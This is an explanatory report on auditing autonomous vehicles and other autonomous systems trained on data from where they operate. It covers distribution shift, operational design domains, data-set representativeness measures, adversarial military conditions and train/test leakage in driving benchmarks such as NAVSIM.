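# Auditing autonomous systems that are trained on data from where they operate

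## Why a system trained in its own surroundings is hard to audit

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one, such as a robotaxi, a delivery drone, a warehouse robot or a software agent that operates a computer. Builders often train these systems on records of the same streets, buildings or tasks in which the systems already work. In an audit, someone other than the builders examines whether the evidence supports a claim about how the system behaves in use, for instance that a robotaxi service injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same streets. Much of the evidence that builders offer comes from the same collection of records as the training data, which makes it hard to tell how the system will behave in situations outside those records.

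How much an auditor can check depends on access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) sorts possible examiners by what they can see. A company's own team sees the model, the data and the training process. A trusted third party typically reads documents and runs tests under controlled conditions, a regulator may get somewhat more access, and outside researchers can only supply inputs and observe the outputs. Checking whether the training and test records overlap requires seeing both, so an outside researcher usually has to rely on what the company says.

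### Basic terms

A system's training distribution is the mix of situations it learned from and how often each occurred. If it rained during one in fifty of the recorded miles, rain makes up 2% of the distribution.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions that the builders designed the system for. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) includes conditions of place, time and environment, and the state of the vehicle, such as its speed and what its sensors can pick up. An ODD may include snow without indicating how often it snows. The operational profile adds how often each kind of situation occurs in use. For an autonomous vehicle, *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) builds the profile by sorting possible inputs into bins and assigning each bin a probability.

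Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system learned from and those it now encounters. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes several kinds. Let x be the system's sensor input and y the correct interpretation of it. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a vision model trained on daytime images might be used at night, when pedestrians look different but are still pedestrians. In a concept shift, p(x) stays the same while p(y|x) changes, as when a new traffic law alters what drivers must do at an unchanged sign.

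A car can stay inside its operational design domain (ODD) and still encounter things it never learned to recognize. Hodge and colleagues give the example of traffic signs. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside the ODD, while a rare European sign lies inside it but may appear in too few training pictures for the model to learn. The model may also fail to learn a sign because of the training settings the engineers chose, even though those settings gave the best overall score.

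A small formula ties these terms together. Let p(s) be the share of miles that fall in situation s, and f(s) the chance per mile that the software fails there. The overall failure rate is then

F = Σ p(s) · f(s),

summed over all situations. The operational profile supplies p, and f belongs to one particular release of the software. An auditor wants F for the use that is about to begin, and usually has estimates of p and f from a use that is already over.

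### The data loop

Engineers call the usual way of improving these systems a data engine or data flywheel. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, describe it as a cycle and name Tesla, Aurora, Momenta and Rivian among the companies that run one. For a robotaxi fleet it goes roughly like this:

1. The cars record what their sensors measured and what the software did.
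2. Engineers, mostly through automatic tools, pick out the small part of the recordings that looks useful.
3. People or labelling programs mark what each recording contains: a cyclist, a red light, a closed lane.
4. Engineers retrain the driving model on the enlarged collection.
5. They test the new version on other recordings from the same fleet, and in a simulator that also draws on the fleet's data.
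6. They release it, and the cars start recording again.

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how Waymo, the American robotaxi company, corrects its driving software. A program called the Critic flags poor driving in the logs. Waymo generates better behaviour for the same events and uses it to train a new version. The new version then drives in a simulator, and the Critic verifies the fix. Waymo releases it only if the company's safety framework finds no unreasonable risk. The driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one underlying model.

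Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that without a discerning Critic the driving software risks "grading its own homework". Some of that risk remains because the driving software, the simulator and the Critic share an underlying model. If that model represents some kind of object badly, the car may misjudge the object, the simulator may draw it wrongly and the Critic may miss both errors. Waymo adds checks from outside these three systems, including human judgement before release and a separate onboard system that tests each planned path against physical limits and traffic law. An audit could reasonably examine how independent those checks are in practice.

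### What the loop does to the evidence

**Test cases resemble training cases.** Engineers hold back some recordings for testing, but these come from the same streets, the same sensors and often the same week as the training recordings. The University of York's *Sufficiency of training data* says developers should show that a model's performance on test data is not much worse than on training data. This comparison can detect a model that has only memorised its training data, but it is much less useful when a test scene shows a junction that another car filmed for the training set ten minutes earlier. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) found that driving models score better in places that appear in their training data. Test scores can also hide labelling errors, because a labelling program that misses children on scooters will miss them in both sets.

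Hodge and colleagues trace the habit to a "closed-world assumption". Developers often assume that training data, test data and data from later use all come from the same distribution. The risk is that the estimate of f(s) will be too low for every place the car has not memorised.

**Logs hold only the situations that earlier versions got into.** A self-driving car's actions affect what it records next. Suppose one release waits for a long gap in oncoming traffic before it turns across the road. Its logs will hold thousands of turns into long gaps and hardly any into short ones. If the next release takes shorter gaps, the old logs will contain almost nothing about how oncoming drivers react, however many miles they cover.

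*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes the general effect, mainly for web services. A model may influence the selection of its own future training data, which makes its behaviour hard to predict before release. Sculley and colleagues suggest adding some randomness to the model's choices, or keeping part of the data out of its influence. Randomness does little harm when a web page is choosing which product to show, but it is unsafe when a car is deciding whether to pull out.

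Waymo makes much the same observation when arguing for its own data. It says that no amount of human driving can reproduce the situations and reactions that the software encounters when it is fully in charge. That is plausible, and it also applies between software releases. Miles driven by the old software cannot fully reproduce what the new software will encounter, because other road users respond to the car in front of them.

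**The surroundings and the software keep changing.** Cities dig up roads, open schools and alter junctions, which changes p(s). Retraining changes f(s), sometimes in situations the engineers didn't mean to affect. Sculley and colleagues call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Because a learned model mixes all its inputs, training a car on new examples of fire engines can alter what it does at roundabouts. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) therefore treats a thorough retraining, or a move to another country, as a possible change in the failure rate. It models the rates before and after as two unknown quantities with a joint probability distribution. How much the old miles count towards the new rate then depends on how closely the assessor believes the two rates are linked, which the old miles alone cannot establish.

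### The case for local data

Despite these difficulties, training a system where it will operate can still make sense. A robotaxi has to drive in a particular city, and knowledge of that city helps. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports on a planner trained only on recordings from Boston. Its collision rate was 0.01% in Boston and between 0.10% and 0.51% in three districts of Singapore, roughly ten to fifty times higher. Part of that gap may reflect memory of Boston's streets rather than driving skill. Singapore is also a severe test because traffic there drives on the left.

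*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) investigates what kind of local knowledge matters. In simulated nine-second traffic scenarios, a car had to reach a set point. A model trained to imitate Boston drivers succeeded in 42% of the Singapore scenarios, and the same kind of model trained on 3,200 Singapore scenarios succeeded in 55%. The researchers then had the Boston model practise against copies of itself on Singapore's map, with only speed limits and traffic density added. Its success rate rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on the version. Most of the gain came from a drop in failures where the car left the road, from 36.0% of scenarios to 0.9%. Adding recordings of Singapore drivers to this practice improved results only modestly.

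The simulation left out perception, and the researchers do not claim that the result shows readiness for real streets. Still, it weakens the case that a builder must choose between adapting a system well and testing it well. If a map supplies much of the local benefit, a builder can reserve a good share of the local driving records for testing and still get much of that benefit.

Another ten million miles of data from one city may prepare a system for the next city less well than fewer miles from several cities. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (Jaiswal, 2026) compared models by a "surprise" score on scenarios from Miami and Austin, where lower is better. A model trained on 63,000 scenarios from two data sets combined scored 0.228. Training on the same number from only one of them gave 0.273, and training on 200,000 from the other gave 0.264. This evidence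 is indirect, because the score measures how well a model anticipates traffic, not how safely a car drives.

### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, is a car industry standard for systems that work as built but still do harm because their specification or performance falls short. ISO gives the example of an emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway. The standard calls the circumstance that caused the mistake a triggering condition. ISO notes that such weaknesses in specification or performance are especially relevant to machine learning.

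The standard classifies scenarios by whether anyone has identified them and whether they lead the system to behave dangerously. The examples below are invented.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A parked van on a wide street, which the car passes correctly in every test | Low sun behind a traffic light, which the engineers know the cameras misread |
| **Unknown** | A carnival float that nobody thought to test and that the car would handle well | A situation that nobody has identified and in which the car would behave dangerously |

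According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), developers must evaluate the known unsafe scenarios one by one and change the system until their probability is acceptable. For the unknown unsafe scenarios, they must show by statistical testing, with sufficient confidence, that the remaining risk is low enough. The number of scenarios in a group doesn't measure its risk, because one common unsafe scenario can add more risk than a thousand rare ones.

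According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the standard is original because it explicitly addresses unknown unsafe scenarios. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that the standard offers sixteen methods for evaluating the remaining risk but does not supply the number of hazardous scenarios or their probability, which leaves users the hard part of determining both.

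An auditor can deal with the known unsafe group by asking for the list, repeating the tests and checking the repairs, but there is no list of the unknown unsafe group. Each turn of the data loop also makes the remaining failures harder to find, because it repairs the ones that the builders' tools can detect and leaves the rest. Unknown unsafe scenarios can involve common situations. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses, which are an everyday sight on American roads. A release that changes f(s) can also turn a known safe scenario into an unsafe one without anyone noticing until a car meets it.

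### An invented robotaxi service

Some later calculations use an invented service that runs 1,000 robotaxis in City A, logs 50 million miles there a year, and releases new software every six weeks. It is about to open in City B, where it has logged no miles.

The invented service's 50,000 miles per car per year is realistic. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put Waymo's fleet at about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, and *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) reported that the fleet was adding 50 million miles a quarter, which comes to roughly the same mileage per car.

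Each release collects about 5.8 million miles of driving in its six weeks of use. The 50 million miles that the company can quote for the year therefore come from eight or nine different versions of the software.

Suppose that a tram crosses a car's path once every 100,000 miles in City A and once every 1,000 miles in City B, and that every release mishandles one in a thousand of these encounters. In City A, the fleet meets 500 trams a year and can expect one failure every two years. Each release meets about 58 trams before the next release replaces it, and has a 94% chance of mishandling none of them. With the same software and yearly mileage in City B, the fleet would meet 50,000 trams and mishandle about 50 of them, nearly one a week.

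## Describing the operating conditions and measuring how well the data cover them

### Settling the claim

An auditor cannot check the statement that a robotaxi service is "safe in City B", because it leaves open which software, which streets and which kinds of harm. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, drew on 74 published studies and a survey of 128 practitioners to work out what an audit needs. On their account, a claim has to identify the system, the behaviour it should show, the conditions in which it should show it, and the criterion for deciding whether it did. The company in the invented example might offer this:

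*Release 9 of the driving software, on the current model of car, will cause fewer than two injury crashes per million miles in the central districts of City B, by day and night and in any weather except snow.*

The release number matters because the company's yearly mileage comes from eight or nine versions of the software. The word "cause" is a weakness because people could dispute who was at fault after every crash. An auditor would do better to count every crash that involves one of the cars and injures someone. Counting injury crashes would still leave out harms such as blocking an ambulance, which need their own claim and limit.

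Setting a threshold of two crashes per million miles is a choice about acceptable risk, which neither engineering alone nor recent international rules can settle. In June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The proposal for one of the texts, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, to monitor vehicles after release, and to document a safety case. According to the record of a UNECE meeting that March, the rules rely more on these requirements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This leaves much of the work of defending a threshold to the manufacturer, and much of the work of challenging it to whoever examines the safety case.

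A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, describes the general form as a claim about some property, with the arguments and evidence that support it. This structure lets an auditor challenge a particular step. If the claim covers wet nights but the evidence comes from dry afternoons, the evidence does not support that claim, however many miles the company has logged.

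An audit should also examine which conditions a claim excludes and why. In *Tests and Audit Requirements*, a report from the French PRISSMA project on approving automated transport, Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues say the scope of an approval should specify the vehicle's mission, the AI components under test and how the assessment is divided between audit, simulation, test track and open road, and should give a reason for every exclusion. Their example of an operational design domain (ODD), for a trial in Paris, excludes roundabouts and U-turns because the test track had none. That is sensible for a trial, but an ODD based on the test site gives little information about the streets a service will later use.

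### What the standards require of the data

For cars, the specification to start from is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), which covers safety and AI. Its chapter on data treats a data set much as engineers treat a brake or a sensor, starting with a safety analysis and moving on to requirements, design and implementation. The properties that the data should have include accuracy, traceability, independence between data sets, completeness and representativeness. Completeness means that the data include every relevant condition, and representativeness means that the conditions appear in the right proportions.

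*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, shows how the stages fit together for a program that detects objects on the road. The example builds towards an assurance argument but doesn't address every requirement in the specification.

The University of York's method for assuring machine learning, AMLAS, groups data requirements under relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and requires developers to justify that their data meet them. UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, requires a safety case but sets no pass mark for performance. The Safety-Critical Systems Club compares its objectives for autonomous systems with both. Its working group acknowledges that those objectives are based more on theory than on practice and are not yet "proven through use".

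Much of this depends on judgement, including what counts as a condition. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, point out that ISO/PAS 8800 calls for well-defined coverage of the operating domain but leaves the boundaries between categories to other standards or to experts. Those boundaries can determine whether the data appear adequate. If any wet road counts as rain, for example, a data set containing mostly drizzle will appear adequate for a city with heavy downpours. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, similarly criticise ISO 21448 for requiring data sets to approximate the real world well without offering practical guidance on collecting them.

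Aviation may get a more definite standard. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is likely to expect test data to be representative on each parameter of the operational design domain (ODD), such as altitude or closing speed, and to cover the parameters in pairs, so that each value of one occurs with each value of another. Auditors can check both, which is an improvement on "sufficient", but data that meet both expectations can still have a serious gap.

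### The designed domain and the area served

Before comparing frequencies, an auditor has to decide what to compare the data with. ISO 34503, the standard for describing operational design domains (ODDs), distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain (TOD), the real conditions the system may encounter where it works. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that the TOD is often broader than the ODD.

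The distinction is central to OASISS, a data-set assessment framework from the University of Warwick and Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) gives the example of a car that isn't designed for snow but will operate in London, where it sometimes snows. Even if the ODD excludes snow, it may start to fall during a journey. The car then has to recognise the snow and get its passengers somewhere safe, so its builders need snowy data to train and test that response.

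OASISS has three steps. Assessors first check that the data cover both the ODD and the conditions of the area served, so a data set for London with no snow would fail. They then compare how often each condition appears in the data with how often it occurs locally. Finally, the developer may argue, with evidence, that a remaining gap is acceptable. Warwick's engineers presented the framework to UN vehicle regulators in September 2025. *Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems* (2025), from WMG, the same university department, dates from the same month.

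An auditor's independence matters most in the third step, because the developer writes the justification. OASISS assesses data, so Warwick's announcement overstates what the framework can do by describing it as a way to determine whether a self-driving product is safe enough for the road. A company could train a poor driving system on an excellent data set, and only tests of the system would reveal the problem.

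### Comparing the data with the area of use

To measure representativeness, the assessor first lists attributes such as road type, weather, light and traffic. The assessor then divides each attribute into levels, such as dry and rain for weather, and forms every combination of levels. The assessor can easily count the share of the data in each combination, but needs another source for how often each combination occurs in the area of use.

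One common measure of the gap is the total variation distance. If a_k is the share of category k in the data and b_k its share in the area of use, then

D = ½ Σ |a_k − b_k|.

D is 0 when the shares match exactly and 1 when the two have no category in common. It is also the largest difference between the two in the combined share of any group of categories.

Suppose that the invented company wants to support its claim about City B with test data from City A, and that the assessor considers only weather and light:

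| Condition | Share of City A test data | Share of City B miles | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 56% | 66% | +10 |
| Dry, night | 24% | 14% | −10 |
| Rain, day | 14% | 4% | −10 |
| Rain, night | 6% | 16% | +10 |

The distance is half of 0.40, or 0.20. In City B the rain mostly falls at night, a difference that only the joint frequencies show. Rain makes up 20% of the miles in both cities and night makes up 30%, so an assessor who compared weather alone and then light alone would find no difference. Every pairing of weather and light also occurs in the City A data, so the data would pass both of the checks that EASA is likely to want, at least on a plain reading of them.

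This difference can determine whether the same software passes the audit. Suppose the software has one injury crash per million miles in most conditions and ten per million in rain at night. Weighted by City A's frequencies, the overall rate is 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 10 = 1.54 per million, which meets the company's limit of two. With City B's frequencies, it is 0.84 × 1 + 0.16 × 10 = 2.44, which exceeds the limit.

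In practice nobody knows City B's shares exactly. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues deal with this by combining observations with a prior, which is an estimate that the assessor holds before seeing the observations. Let y_k be the prior share of category k, c_k the number of observations in that category and n the total number of observations. The new estimate is

(n₀ · y_k + c_k) / (n₀ + n),

where n₀ is the weight of the prior, expressed as a number of imaginary observations. Since assessors can seldom defend one exact value of n₀, the researchers use a range and report the distance as a range too.

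Suppose observers sample 100 miles of City B traffic at random over a year and find exactly the shares in the table. The assessor uses City A's shares as the prior and gives them a weight of between 5 and 20 observations. The estimate for rain at night is then between 14.3% and 15.5%, and the distance is between 0.17 and 0.19. The range for rain at night reflects only the assessor's doubt about the prior. Sixteen wet night miles in a sample of 100 would be unsurprising if the true share were anything from about 10% to 24%. Even that wider range would be too narrow if the observers collected all 100 miles in one wet week, because the method treats each observation as independent of the others.

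The published demonstration of the method illustrates a different danger. It uses five attributes with two levels each, giving 32 categories, and a suite of 1,600 artificial scenarios. The researchers deliberately overrepresented difficult conditions, giving adverse weather 1.4 times its normal weight, urban roads 1.3 times and night 1.25 times. Yet they estimated the distance between the suite and the area of use at between 0.001 and 0.005, and concluded that the suite was highly representative.

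That result is suspiciously good. The extra weight on urban roads alone raises their share from 40% in the baseline to about 46% in the suite, which implies a distance from the baseline of at least 0.06. The example probably uses the suite's own counts as the observations of the area of use. In that case, the estimate for the area is almost a copy of the suite, and the reported distance equals the suite's true distance from the prior multiplied by n₀ / (n₀ + 1,600). With n₀ at 20, the multiplier is about 0.012, so even a suite that had nothing in common with the prior would have scored about 0.012. The published distances for n₀ of 5, 10 and 20 rise almost exactly in proportion to this multiplier.

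The example is a demonstration, and its flaw is more in the inputs than in the method. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues warn that the suite and the description of the area of use often come from the same limited data, and that treating them as independent can hide shared biases. This overlap is normal for a fleet that uses one set of logs for training, testing and traffic statistics. An auditor should therefore get the reference frequencies from outside the fleet. The researchers cite earlier work that used OpenStreetMap, weather services, traffic counters and accident databases.

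### Too many combinations, and attributes nobody listed

Two attributes with two levels each make four combinations, but ten attributes with five levels each make about 9.8 million. The invented service logs 5.8 million miles with each release, so even if the cars spread their driving evenly, each combination would get less than one mile. Real traffic is far from even, so most combinations would have no miles.

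Pairwise coverage keeps the number of combinations manageable. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and with 25 combinations of levels in each pair, there are 1,125 combinations to find. But a data set can include all of them and still contain no case of low sun, a wet road and worn lane markings together. Sahu and Carlan describe a tool that measures coverage of combinations and suggests new ones to collect. Some suggestions make little sense, such as sun with snow and a rainbow, so engineers filter them by how likely they are and how hard they would be to obtain. This filtering is necessary, but an engineer who has only seen City A may well dismiss conditions that occur every week in City B.

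Sahu and Carlan also favour test data that make the system fail. When they enlarged the test sets for a stop-sign detector and a program that finds railway track, performance dropped, which they took as a sign that the additions were useful. Adding hard cases this way helps find faults but gives a poor estimate of how often they occur in traffic. An auditor therefore needs to know which purpose a test set serves and how many extra hard cases it includes.

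The distance measure changes little when a rare condition becomes more common. Trams cross the cars' path a hundred times as often in City B as in City A. If the assessor adds "tram crossing" to the list of attributes, this difference raises the distance by at most about 0.001, even though the number of mishandled trams also rises a hundredfold. A low distance limits how much the failure rate can change only if the assessor also knows how badly the software does in its worst category. An auditor should check the categories one by one, starting with those in which a failure would do the most harm.

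If nobody lists trams as part of the operating domain, they don't affect the score for how representative the data are. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) observes that descriptions of the operating domain depend on human understanding of what varies, and that these descriptions shape data collection, testing and use. One oversight can therefore affect every later stage. MATT3R, a company that sells driving data and so has an interest in the matter, says that ODDs usually omit small details such as the angle of the light, the reflectivity of clothing and glare on the windscreen, which OASISS includes.

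An existing list of driving situations can help auditors measure coverage. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) measured coverage against 95 types of conflict from a large American study of human drivers. People labelled a small set of driving scenes, a vision-language model learned to label more, and a smaller program learned to predict those labels from the car's own processed sensor data. The list is valuable because it is independent of the fleet, though it comes from human driving and may omit conflicts that only robotaxis cause. The labelling is less independent because it relies on the car's perception system. If that system discards the evidence that a cyclist was present, a program that uses its output may also miss the conflict.

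*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Koester and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach, deriving the ODD automatically from recorded data because hand-written descriptions are often incomplete. This may capture relationships between conditions that no engineer would think to write down, but it cannot reveal conditions missing from the recordings. If the company derived its ODD from City A's logs, the logs would almost necessarily cover the ODD, and trams would still barely appear in it, even though a street map of City B would show the tram lines.

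The safety engineer Simon Burton argues that some uncertainty of this kind cannot be removed, because the surroundings are too complex for any finite description, and that a safety case should therefore state what remains. Companies may comply with boilerplate, but a statement is useful only if it is specific enough to act on. For City B, the company might state that the share of driving in rain at night is known only to lie between 10% and 24%, that the attribute list came from City A's engineers and a map, and that nobody has checked the list against local accident records. If there are ten crashes per million miles in rain at night and one per million in other conditions, that range alone puts the overall rate between 1.9 and 3.2 crashes per million miles. The company could then collect more evidence, or exclude rainy nights from the service until it does.

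### When an adversary changes the conditions

In war, an opponent who discovers that a drone fails in smoke will make smoke, whereas City B's weather does not depend on how well the cars handle rain. The frequencies p in the formula F = Σ p(s) · f(s) then come to depend on the failure rates f, and they increase for the situations in which the system is weakest. If an opponent could control the robotaxis' conditions in the same way, the relevant crash rate would be the wet-night rate of ten per million, however rare wet nights had been. Even a data set that perfectly matches last month's fighting offers little protection against an opponent who changes the conditions.

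The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats the absence of realistic data on how adversaries will behave in future conflicts as a basic limit on the evidence. Adversaries also hide their plans and mislead observers. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has also warned that the data reaching an autonomous system in a conflict may be incomplete, low-quality or deliberately false.

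There are also more conditions than on a city street. The guidebook lists weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and enemy actions among the factors, and estimates that their combinations could easily run to billions or trillions. Vendors may also call the existing data proprietary and refuse to share them with independent government evaluators, who then can't calculate a distance of any kind.

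Military users also put systems to uses they were not designed for. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. The crews could judge whether the new technique worked, but with an autonomous system much of that judgement shifts to the testers. The department's guidebook describes a hypothetical surveillance aircraft that relies on GPS and was built for a minor conflict, but is then sent into a major one where the enemy jams the signal. Data from one front can likewise be misleading on another, because the terrain, the equipment and the opponent's tactics may differ.

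For such cases the guidebook recommends adversarial testing, in which testers play the opponent and look for weaknesses, along with further tests after the military has accepted the system. It does not claim that these methods are sufficient. Adversarial testing suits the problem because it searches for situations where f is high instead of assuming that p will stay the same. But it finds only the weaknesses that the testers are inventive enough to exploit, and an enemy may have more time and a stronger motive. An auditor can reasonably support a claim that a drone recognised certain vehicles, over certain terrain, against the decoys that the testers tried. That claim does not cover a new decoy or a move to another front, and the commander needs to know this before sending the drone.

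## Checking that the test data are separate from the training data

Test data can have the right mix of weather, light and roads and still give too high a score if the software was trained on recordings of the same places. Data leakage is overlap between training and test data that makes a test score better than performance on new cases. It is common well beyond driving. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. In research on predicting civil wars, complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, but they did not do substantially better once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors.

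### How fleet records leak

Suppose that engineers cut City A's recordings into frames half a second apart and randomly set aside a fifth of them for testing. At 20 miles an hour, a car moves about 4.5 metres between frames. The frames just before and after a test frame are both in the test set only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The other 96% of test frames have a near-copy in the training data, with the same cyclist and the same raindrops on the lens. This is leakage by drive, and engineers can prevent it by putting all the frames from each drive in the same set.

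Keeping drives whole does not prevent leakage by place, because a fleet passes the same streets repeatedly. Suppose the engineers assign whole drives at random, still keeping a fifth for testing, and ten drives have passed a certain junction. When one of those drives is in the test set, the junction is new to the software only if the other nine are also in the test set. The chance of that is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. The invented service will have passed most junctions in City A far more than ten times.

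Leakage by time occurs when the software trains on recordings made after the test recordings, since a car in service can't have data from the future. If the city builds a traffic island in March and the training data run to April, a test on March recordings can't show how the software handles an island it has never encountered. Training on earlier recordings and testing on later ones prevents leakage by time but not leakage by place, since the cars drive down the same streets in both periods.

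### The earlier finding in online mapping

In online mapping, a neural network draws the lane lines, road edges and crossings around a car from its current sensor data. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2024) examined two public data sets used for this task. nuScenes has 1,000 short drives from Boston and Singapore, and Argoverse 2 has 1,000 from six American cities. The makers of both split them into training and test data by time, which is fair for testing whether a network detects other vehicles. But the cars kept returning to the same few square kilometres. In nuScenes, 85.5% of the test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample, and in Argoverse 2, 41.9% did.

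Lilja and colleagues divided the maps into separate regions for training and testing, which reduced the overlap to 1.1% in one dataset and zero in the other, and then retrained the networks. Accuracy is usually scored from 0 to 100, based on how many of the drawn lines lie close to the true ones. The score of MapTRv2, one of the best networks, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2.

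Leakage can also mislead engineers about what to improve. When Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, its validation score rose from 61.5 to 86.4 on the standard division, but only from 26.7 to 27.2 on the regional division. A company that relied on the standard division would conclude that it should keep recording the same streets, even though the extra frames hardly improved the network's maps of new streets.

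Poh and colleagues found the same problem in driving. They tested SparseDrive, the planner from the earlier Boston-to-Singapore comparison, on nuScenes data split by region, with both cities still in the training data. Its average collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. Collisions can therefore increase about tenfold on new streets, even in cities that the planner was trained on.

In these comparisons, each version of a network was tested on the test set from its own split of the data, so some of the difference may come from harder test scenes.

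### The NAVSIM study

Poh and colleagues removed this weakness in their main experiment, which used NAVSIMv1, the standard benchmark for planners that turn sensor data directly into a path. Its scenes come from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. The planner receives recorded sensor data up to one moment and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A program moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat what they did in the recording. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, defines the score for a scene as

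score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a fixed object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise. EP is the car's progress as a share of what a reference planner could safely achieve. TTC is 1 if the car always keeps enough time to avoid a collision, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable. A safe and comfortable path with 80% of the possible progress scores 11/12, or 0.92. If a corner of the car crosses the road edge, the same path scores 0. Researchers usually multiply the average by 100. On that scale, human drivers score about 95, and a car that holds its speed and direction scores 22.

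In NAVSIMv1, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Poh and colleagues assigned whole regions of each city to training, validation or testing, which reduced the share to 0.2%. They then trained one version of each planner on the standard division and another on the regional division. They compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had seen in training. The standard version had usually trained on other drives past the same spot, while the regional version had not.

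| Planner | Sensors | Standard version | Regional version | Loss in points | Share of plans scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Cameras and lidar | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 | 5.4% → 10.6% |
| Latent TransFuser | Cameras | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 | 12.1% → 15.1% |
| DrivoR | Cameras | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 | 2.7% → 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP | None | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 | 28.4% → 30.1% |

Ego-MLP uses only the car's own motion and its navigation command, so it can't recognise a place. Its loss of 1.5 points roughly shows how much the different mix of training scenes matters. For example, the regional training set has about 50% more scenes from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left.

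Using the same test scenes for both versions made a large difference to the result. When each version was tested on its own test set, Latent TransFuser lost only 0.3 points and Ego-MLP gained 2.3, because the two sets contain different scenes. An auditor who saw only those figures could have concluded that leakage barely mattered.

### Where the points went

The standard versions of DiffusionDrive and DrivoR were ahead mainly in places their training data covered, whereas a general improvement in driving would have put them ahead everywhere. Poh and colleagues sorted the 7,941 scenes by whether a drive in the standard training data had passed within 5 metres in roughly the same direction. In the 6,769 scenes where one had, the standard version of DiffusionDrive led by 6.9 points and that of DrivoR by 4.0. In the other 1,172 scenes, DiffusionDrive's lead was 0.7 points, which chance could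 explain, and DrivoR's was 0.3. Ego-MLP showed no clear difference between the two groups.

The standard version of Latent TransFuser led by 5.0 points at the visited places and trailed by 2.8 points at the others. The deficit came from about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore. It may reflect the extra Singapore scenes in the regional training set, but a direct test of this was inconclusive.

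Training DiffusionDrive on a place raised its score almost as much as training it on the test scene itself. The standard version led by about 7 points in scenes that only it had trained on.

Most of the loss came from plans that scored zero, which calls for some caution because the score drops sharply at the road edge. On one narrow street in Pittsburgh, the regional versions planned a path a few decimetres further left than the standard versions and scored 0 instead of 0.98. About half of DrivoR's loss came from plans that left the road by less than half a metre. DiffusionDrive's loss was more serious, because plans that left the road by half a metre or more accounted for 2.7 of the 6 points it lost.

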